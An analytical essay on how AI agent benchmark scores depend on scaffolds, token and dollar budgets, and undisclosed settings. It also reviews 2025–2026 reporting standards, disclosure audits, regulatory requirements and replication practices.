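A three-point threshold is, if anything, too low. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) describes the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard as having 89 tasks with five attempts at each, or 445 results per agent. Even if those results were independent, the 95% interval around a score of 50% would extend 4.6 points either way. Anthropic puts the ordinary statistical interval at 1 to 2 points, but an interval that narrow would require many more attempts. The leaderboard also had 101 agents in 23 scaffolds, so a gap between two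 entries may come from the model, the scaffold, the machine or chance.

### What should be equal?

Some testers want every model to use the same scaffold. The Center for AI Safety runs all models in a plain command-line scaffold called Terminus-2 "to ensure a fair comparison", according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The argument is that if the scaffold, tools and limits are the same, a difference in scores must come from the model, and no company can score higher because its engineers spent longer on the software around its model. HAL started from this position. Before then, testers had run four or more of its models in the same scaffold on only two of its nine benchmarks.

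A common scaffold isn't necessarily neutral. When all four Claude models were run with CORE-Agent, the one that was probably the best ranked third. The HAL team had assumed that models and scaffolds were only loosely connected, but now doubts this. It is considering choosing scaffolds to suit particular models, and has meanwhile stopped adding new models to the leaderboard.

The opposite view is that each model should run in whatever scaffold suits it best. Customers mostly use Claude models in Claude Code and OpenAI's models in Codex, and if developers train their models for these products, a test in other software measures a combination of model and scaffold that few people would choose. The argument is stronger for tests of dangerous abilities, because an attacker will use whatever works. Kapoor and colleagues also found that a scaffold built for the task beat their general-purpose one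 in 9 of 12 runs on CORE-Bench and 11 of 12 on a short version of SWE-bench Verified.

But testers can't tell when they have found a model's best set-up. HAL published 42% for Opus 4.5 in good faith, and the score was corrected within about a week because someone at the model's developer took an interest. If nobody takes an interest in another model's result, its published score could stay far too low.

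The third proposal is to publish the whole curve of performance against computation, rather than look for one right budget. Noam Brown, who helped develop OpenAI's first reasoning models, proposed evaluating models this way in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the ICML conference in 2026. He argued that single scores hide trends in both ability and safety. He also wants companies' safety frameworks to allow for the large amounts of computation that people might realistically use. McFadyen and colleagues similarly recommend testing every model over the same wide range of budgets.

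A single score can leave out how a model's performance changes with its token budget and how much the tokens cost. In an invented example, model A scores 40% with 1 million tokens and gains 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in tokens, while model B scores 35% with 1 million tokens and gains 25 points for every tenfold increase. A million tokens cost $1 with A and $5 with B.

| Budget for each model | Model A | Model B |
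|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 40% | 35% |
| 10 million tokens | 50% | 60% |
| $10 | 50% | 42.5% |
| $100 | 60% | 67.5% |

The curves cross at about 2.2 million tokens when the budget is set in tokens, and at about $32 when it is set in dollars. A company selling A could honestly publish the first row, and a company selling B could publish the second. A's run is the same in the second and third rows, but the ranking differs because $10 buys only 2 million of B's tokens.

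METR (2026), a research group that measures what agents can do, lists other ways to summarise such curves, including the spending needed to reach a fixed score. To reach 50%, A needs 10 million tokens and B needs 4 million, but A's run costs $10 and B's costs $20.

METR also points out that a tester can draw a curve by running the agent separately at each budget, or by running it once with a large budget and noting when it succeeds, as McFadyen and colleagues did. The results may differ, because an agent told it has only 1 million tokens may plan differently. Epoch AI tells its agents their budget and reminds them after every turn how much remains. METR thinks testers should do this, but says nobody knows how much difference it makes.

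Measuring how scores change with budget is also expensive. AISI found that success on its hacking tasks rises by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles. This gives a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic budget axis, and Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that each further point on such a line takes a larger increase in budget than the last. If using ten times the tokens adds 20 points, going from 20% to 80% takes a thousand times the tokens. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average, so five runs of each of the 71 puzzles would cost about $3,500 per model.

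Cheaper runs may replace some of the more expensive ones. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues report in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. They were less able to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, which is what a safety tester most wants to know.

Curves don't settle the argument about scaffolds, since every curve is produced with a particular scaffold. The most convincing evidence that one model is better than another would be a small grid of results, with both models tested in each company's scaffold and in a common one, at two or three budgets. If the same model wins throughout, the settings don't matter much. A buyer only needs to compare the two products at the price they expect to pay.

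### Tokens, dollars and hours

Matching models on tokens has a further problem, which is that tokens differ in what they cost. Most of an agent's tokens come from rereading its own record, and providers usually store that text and charge much less for reading it again. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) compared a single agent with one that hands parts of the job to copies of itself. On one set of tasks that both solved, they used:

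| | Single agent | Recursive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stored text, reread | 1,021,000 | 153,000 |
| New input | 1,000 | 31,000 |
| Output | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Total tokens | about 1,029,000 | 196,000 |

The single agent used five times as many tokens in total as the recursive one but wrote half as many. At Opus 4.5 prices ($5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens), with stored text at a tenth of the input price, the single agent would cost about $0.67 and the recursive one about $0.53. The single agent would therefore use five times as much of a total-token budget while costing only about a quarter more. Epoch AI addresses this on SWE-bench Verified by setting separate limits of 2 million tokens for new text and 20 million for rereading.

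Token use is also erratic. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) cites earlier work in which two identical runs differed in token use by a factor of 30. In its own experiments, replacing a full task specification with a plain description of the problem raised token use by 29.7%. Two testers who set the same budget but word the task differently may therefore get different amounts of useful work from their agents.

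HAL's main comparison plots accuracy against cost in dollars, which reflects what a customer pays, and marks the frontier, the models that no other model beats at the same or lower cost. Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for one of eight benchmarks, but for three when Kapoor and colleagues used tokens instead of dollars. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in SeeAct scored 42% for $171, while Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use scored 40% for $1,577. A list of scores alone would show a near tie. Because prices change (OpenAI's o3 became 80% cheaper after its release), testers should publish token counts by type so that readers can apply current prices.

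Irregular, a security company that works with AISI, suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. Suppose 100 attempts with a $1 limit on each cost $100 in total and succeed twice, or $50 per success. With a $5 limit, they might cost $450 and succeed 30 times, or $15 per success. With a $20 limit, they might cost $1,500 and succeed 40 times, or $37.50 per success. The $5 limit gives the lowest cost per success, but a tester who wants to know the most the agent can do would still choose the $20 limit.

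Time is the worst common unit for limiting agents' budgets when outsiders run the tests. Kapoor and colleagues chose not to rank agents by speed because they ran many at once, and providers' rate limits slowed some of them down. Terminal-Bench sets its official limits in minutes, so an agent whose provider is busy gets fewer turns. Anthropic has noticed its own pass rates changing with the time of day but has not measured the effect.

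## Reporting standards and audits of disclosure, 2025 and 2026

A results table has no room for all the settings behind an agent's score. In 2025 and 2026, several groups designed standard records for these settings. One group also used its records to estimate how often settings are missing.

### A record for every run

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common file format for benchmark results and a public database of results in that format. Each record covers one run of one model. It lists who ran the test, the model, how they accessed it, the generation settings and the scores, with an explanation of what each score measures. An optional companion file holds the prompt, reply and score for every question.

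Reuel and colleagues reprint a real record, from a test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking on GPQA-Diamond that the company Writer ran in April 2026. The right-hand column shows how a fuller record of the same run might look, with invented settings:

| Field | Writer's record | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Writer, Inc., third party | same |
| Harness | wasp 0.3.0 | same |
| Engine | SGLang | SGLang 0.5.6 |
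| Measure | accuracy, from 0 to 1, higher is better | same |
| Score | 0.8434 | same |
| Standard error | – | 0.026 |
| Temperature and top-p | – | 1.0 and 0.95 |
| Token limit per reply | – | 96,000 |
| Prompt template | – | full text |
| Replies per question | – | 1 |

The score equals 167 correct answers out of 198. Writer's record shows that an outsider ran the test and which software they used, but anyone repeating it would have to guess the settings.

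Writer's record is still valid because the format doesn't require any generation settings. Batzner and colleagues made the settings optional so that the database could include existing results, most of which a strict format would have excluded. If a contributor doesn't know a setting, the field stays empty instead of taking a default value. The database also keeps conflicting results, such as LLaMA-65B's two very different scores on MMLU.

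Converters translate the logs of three common harnesses into the format and copy the temperature and token limit where the log contains them. Testers who use one of these harnesses can disclose their settings with almost no work, as with SacreBLEU's signature. But 71% of the database's roughly 229,000 results came not from logs but from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, and papers often leave the settings out.

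How a paper describes its measure can matter as much as the settings. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. Programs calculate it as e^(L/N), where L is the model's total loss on the text and N is the number of either tokens or words. For Llama-2-7B on one standard text, the same L gives 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Someone comparing two papers that both report "perplexity" could mistake that gap for a difference between models.

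### Scores on model pages

Hugging Face began collecting benchmark scores on model pages in February 2026. According to its *Community Evals* (2026), a benchmark's maintainers publish a file that specifies how to run it, and anyone can then submit a score for any model. The score appears on the model's page and in the benchmark's ranking. The model's developer can close a submission and hide the result.

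According to Hugging Face's documentation, a submission needs only the dataset, the task and the value. A note about the set-up, such as "no-tools", is optional, so a score can appear with as little detail about its set-up as one in a launch table.

The EvalEval Coalition, the research network behind Every Eval Ever, wrote a program that converts the project's full records into Hugging Face's short form and links back to the originals (EvalEval Coalition, *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*). It handles four benchmarks so far. Before submitting a score, the program looks for existing scores for the same model, dataset and task, and marks a different value as a conflict. Two correct scores obtained with different settings would also be marked as a conflict, so someone still has to open both records and compare them.

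The word "verified" has two meanings here. Hugging Face gives its "verified" badge to results from evaluations run on its own computing service with a standard harness. EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark* offers a tick to any organisation that submits data through its official account. The tick confirms who submitted the data, but nobody has rerun the test.

### The Evaluation Cards audit

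Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards on this database. Each card joins a result to information about the benchmark and the model, and includes warnings about gaps. One version, for policymakers and other non-specialists, puts the warnings in plain language, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

In June 2026 they applied the same checks to 101,955 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks:

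| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| At least one basic setting missing | 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Token limit missing | 95.6% of the same combinations |
| Temperature missing | 93.9% of the same combinations |
| Agent's plan and limits missing | 100% of combinations from agent tests |
| Only one party reported a score | 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
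| Documentation fields filled in | median of 10.7% per benchmark |
| Organisations' scores more than 5% apart | 51.9% of 181 groups of comparable scores |

The basic settings were the temperature and the token limit. For tests of agents, they also included the harness and the run's plan and limits. The database held results from both the developer and a third party for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, the developers' records included 0.0% of the temperatures and token limits, and the third parties' records included 16.6%. Reuel and colleagues conclude that the reporting gap is most severe when developers report on their own models.

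### What an empty field means

These figures may overstate how often settings go unpublished. The EvalEval Coalition treats every absent field as "a claim not made", and its advice to policy readers goes further, describing an undisclosed detail as a claim "intentionally not made". Neither reading is safe, because the person who copied a score into the database may have left out a setting that had been published.

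Another record that Reuel and colleagues reprint shows this happening. It gives GPT-4o's scores from HELM, including 71.3% on MMLU-Pro, but no temperature or token limit, and it lists the software version as "unknown". HELM publishes the files from its runs, and Batzner and colleagues explain that their converter reads the temperature, top-p and token limit from such files. But the contributor seems to have copied the scores from HELM's summary page instead. The audit therefore counts the settings as missing even if anyone can download them.

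The developers' 0.0% probably has a similar cause. Developers sometimes publish these settings. DeepSeek, for example, gave the temperature, top-p and token limit for R1 in the same report as its scores. So a rate of exactly zero across 180 pairs suggests that contributors copied numbers from tables without the accompanying notes. The comparison with outsiders is weak evidence about who discloses more, because outsiders' results are more likely to arrive as logs.

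Many results have no temperature or token limit to disclose. When a harness scores a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, the model writes no text, so these settings have no effect. The second version of Hugging Face's leaderboard scored four of its six tests this way. The database has 27,444 results from Hugging Face, which equals 4,574 models on six tests, so about 18,300 of them have no temperature to report. If the audit included all of these, they made up more than a third of its combinations.

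Some models also don't let testers choose a temperature. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5 rejected a temperature of zero. In the audit, 202 of GPT-5's 213 results lack a basic setting. The right temperature entry for such a model would be "fixed by the provider". The model's effort level matters more, but the audit doesn't count it as a basic setting. The coalition now asks developers for a longer list of settings, including the reasoning budget, the harness version, the handling of long contexts and the number of attempts.

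The same check is also too lenient. A record passes if it gives a temperature and a token limit, even if it omits the prompt, the engine and the sample count. A score based on a single answer and one based on a majority vote over 64 answers could therefore both pass. The EvalEval Coalition tells developers that about 3% of scores have "complete setup documentation", which is an overstatement if it refers to the 3.5% that passed this check.

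A few large sources strongly influence the percentages. When Batzner and colleagues gave each of the database's 31 formats equal weight, 23% of rows had a temperature, compared with about 6% of the combinations in the audit. The median of 10.7% for documentation mostly reflects the project's own coverage, because software had produced a descriptive card for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a card scored 93% for completeness and the rest scored 11%, so the median is roughly the score of a benchmark without a card.

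Smaller studies that checked the original sources found lower but still high rates of omission. Berriche and colleagues could not recover 61% of the settings they looked for, and McFadyen and colleagues found no token limit in 69% of their sources. Both samples were small and neither was random, but they suggest that testers omit an important setting perhaps six or seven times in ten, rather than more than nine. Reuel and colleagues could settle the question by drawing a few hundred of their results at random and searching the original publications for the missing settings.

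### One party and five points

The finding that 98.2% of pairs have a single reporting party depends on what counts as a party. The paper's formula groups reporters by their relationship to the model, so two independent laboratories would count as one party, but its results refer to organisations. On MMLU-Pro, 166 of 401 models have scores from at least two organisations, but only 12 have scores from both the developer and an outsider.

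The 1.8% figure also gives a little-known variant of an open model the same weight as GPT-5, for which 19 organisations reported results. Few people would want independent scores for most of the 5,816 models, and such scores are much more common for the models that customers compare.

Where several parties did report, the paper gives two rates of disagreement, 7.2% and 51.9%. The lower rate covers the roughly 900 pairs with more than one reporting party, but most of these had no comparable scores. The audit found only 181 groups in which different organisations had scored the same model on the same metric. The higher rate is more informative because it counts only these groups, 94 of which showed disagreement, although it applies to unusually popular models and tests.

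Reuel and colleagues count two scores as divergent if they differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, which is five percentage points for accuracy. They acknowledge that this threshold does not account for chance. More than half the time, two single runs of the small DeepSeek model on AIME 2024 with identical settings would differ by more than five points.

On a large benchmark, the same threshold misses real differences. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error of a score of 80% is a third of a point. A four-point gap between two reports on the same model must have a cause other than chance, but the audit would not flag it. It also would not flag scores of 94% and 99%, though the model makes six times as many mistakes at 94%. Some measures, such as perplexity and word error rate, have no upper limit, so a threshold of 5% of the maximum cannot be applied to them.

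A better check would divide each gap by its standard error, as Epoch AI did with GPQA-Diamond. But that requires testers to report how many questions and runs each score is based on, and many don't.

Some of the disagreements may come from matching the wrong records. The project's software has to match different names for the same model, such as "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and different names for the same benchmark or metric. When the researchers checked 200 names of each kind, it was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. One of their examples of divergence looks doubtful. They report that Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro according to Hugging Face and 61.8% according to Arcadia Impact, but Llama 3.2 is a family of models with 1 to 90 billion parameters, so the two scores may well belong to different models.

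### Other forms, and what regulators ask for

Every Eval Ever has explicit but optional fields for inference settings. The other forms proposed in 2025 mostly cover more than these settings. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) identified reproducibility, accessibility and governance as persistent weaknesses in evaluation reporting, and proposed a disclosure card for individual evaluations. Eval Factsheets, from Florian Bordes and colleagues, is a questionnaire with mandatory and recommended questions, mainly about how a benchmark works and how far to trust it. Batzner and colleagues note that earlier proposals for documenting evaluations leave out a run's low-level settings.

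STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, sets out what developers' model reports should disclose about tests of chemical and biological dangers: which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were active, how they elicited the model's abilities and how uncertain the result is. These details are more useful than the temperature setting when the developer is trying to measure the most a model can do. But STREAM applies only to this narrow group of tests.

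NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026. The document recommends practices for automated benchmark tests of language models, and following it is voluntary.

The European Union comes nearest to a legal requirement for disclosure. Its AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to tell the EU's AI Office how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how scores compare across evaluation settings. They also agree to supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The code mentions adjusting test-time computation, scaffolds and tools so that a test doesn't understate what a model can do.

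Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do. Under the original timetable, the European Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026.

The code calls for developers to disclose almost everything a careful reader would want to know, but only for tests of serious risks such as help with weapons, so it doesn't help customers interpret a mathematics score in a launch table. The regulator receives the full report, while the public gets a summary at most.

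### Fixed plans, saved answers and outside runs

Even a complete form describes only the run that the tester chose to report. With preregistration, a tester publishes the settings and the planned analysis before seeing any scores, and so can't try several temperatures and report only the best. María Victoria Carro and colleagues have drafted a preregistration protocol called PREP-Eval. The Evaluation Cards audit found no benchmark with a link to a preregistration. This is weak evidence about whether evaluators plan ahead, because the project created the data field for these links itself and has not yet connected it to a preregistration system.

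Published answers let outsiders explain score differences and find faults that neither the total scores nor a record of the settings would reveal. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the scores question by question with the official ones. On one benchmark, the two runs followed the same recipe but used different questions because a data-processing library had changed the order of the rows. On another, Pythia's official replies were empty and scored zero, while the rerun produced text and scored slightly higher. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of scores matched, which is consistent with ordinary random sampling.

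Publishing every answer usually reveals the test questions, and developers may then train on them. Testers can reduce this risk by releasing only the score for each question, which is enough to calculate standard errors and to compare two models on the same questions. They can give the full transcripts to auditors.

An outside auditor could also test each new model before launch in both a standard set-up and the developer's own, and publish both scores. A reader would need both to see, for example, how much Opus 4.5's performance on CORE-Bench depended on its scaffold.

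An auditor would also remove differences that remain after disclosure. From o3-mini onwards, OpenAI tested its models on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. A score of 70% on 477 tasks is about 334 successes, which would be between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set, depending on the 23 missing tasks. Both companies disclosed how many tasks they used, but readers can't correct the scores for the difference.

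Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars independently since 1997, is a precedent for auditing AI models. It has changed its tests many times, and it tells buyers not to compare ratings from different periods. An auditor of AI models would face two problems that Euro NCAP largely avoids. The auditor would need some way to confirm that the model it tested is the one that customers get, which was in doubt with o3 and Llama 4 Maverick. And if developers paid for the tests, the auditor would need enough other income to publish results they disliked.

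### Replications and rankings as distributions

ACM's definition of a reproduced result doesn't specify how close a repeat must be to the original. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, propose a criterion for researchers who use language models to label texts. They treat each run as a draw from a distribution of possible results. The original team runs the task many times and reports the centre and spread of the results, and a replication succeeds if it recovers the same distribution. Identical output is neither necessary nor sufficient, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

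The standard also suits benchmark scores, but it is too easy to meet with few runs. With three runs, Blackwell and colleagues' formula allows a repeat of the small DeepSeek model's AIME test to differ by about 21 points either way, so a team could claim to have replicated a published score far from its own. The standard needs a minimum number of runs or a maximum width for the allowed range.

Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, applied similar reasoning to his own ranking. He asked eight models to identify the rules and conditions in a set of prompts, repeated each request, and measured how much the answers agreed. The score is the number of items that two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. If one answer lists A, B and C and another lists B, C and D, the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

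To test the ranking, he drew a new set of prompts at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and ranked the models again on that set. Doing this many times shows how often each model keeps its place:

| Model | Prompts | Agreement | Kept its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| minimax-m2.1 | 3 | 0.96 | 68% |
| gemma3:12b | 22 | 0.94 | 68% |
| mistral-large-3:675b | 19 | 0.80 | 48% |
| ministral-3:8b | 19 | 0.77 | 27% |
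| gpt-oss:20b | 20 | 0.76 | 47% |
| minimax-m2.7 | 6 | 0.70 | 48% |
| qwen3-coder-next | 20 | 0.58 | 86% |
| gpt-oss:120b | 18 | 0.39 | 99% |

Readers can rely on this table to identify the worst model but not the best, because the top-ranked model completed only three prompts. The four models in the middle are nearly interchangeable.

Sarkar's results also depended on his own choices. He had collected the data in several rounds, so some prompts had more than one set of results for the same model. Changing the rule for which set to keep altered four of the eight rows and moved the study's overall figure by 7.1 points. Both rules were reasonable, which is a reason to preregister such choices. He recommends that anyone publishing a ranking also report how stable it is, the raw outputs, the results under alternative analyses, and the date.

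### Objections to more disclosure

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that few people have taken up documentation forms. Requiring a form can also lead people to tick boxes without much thought, as happened with the conference checklists. Asking testers to type the same details into another form will probably fail too. Automatic records are more promising because the harness already has the temperature, the prompt and the number of samples when it runs the test, so the main task is to save these with the score. A conference or ranking could refuse results submitted without this record, which would give testers a reason to keep it.

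Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping some prompts and scaffolds secret, but token limits, effort levels, attempt counts and token counts reveal little about how a scaffold works. A company could mark a sensitive field as withheld and let an auditor run the scaffold privately. Separate labels for "withheld", "not applicable" and "not found" would also fix the worst ambiguity in the Evaluation Cards audit.

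Storing the outputs of a test costs very little compared with rerunning it. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting agent tests or repeated runs. It therefore makes sense to save enough from the original run that other people don't need to repeat it.

Even a complete record doesn't let others repeat a study exactly once the model has been withdrawn. Within ten weeks of Sarkar's measurements, the provider had removed four of his eight models, so nobody can repeat the study as he ran it. If a model is open, others can download the weights and rerun the study on a different engine. For closed models, saved replies are the best substitute. Outsiders can rescore them with another extraction rule, as Verma did, but they can't find out how the model would have responded with a longer limit or a different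 prompt.

The hardest objection to reporting standards is that a company can disclose every setting and still publish an unfair comparison. In its launch table for Gemini Ultra, Google labelled the methods but compared Gemini's vote over 32 samples with GPT-4's single answer.

Standard records could make such mismatches easier to catch. If both results list the sample count, a website can warn readers before they compare them. Evaluation Cards already shows which recorded settings differ when scores diverge, but only for settings that both testers have filled in. A simple publishing rule would work even without the software. A company that compares its model with a rival's under different settings should print at least one pair of scores with matching settings in the same table.
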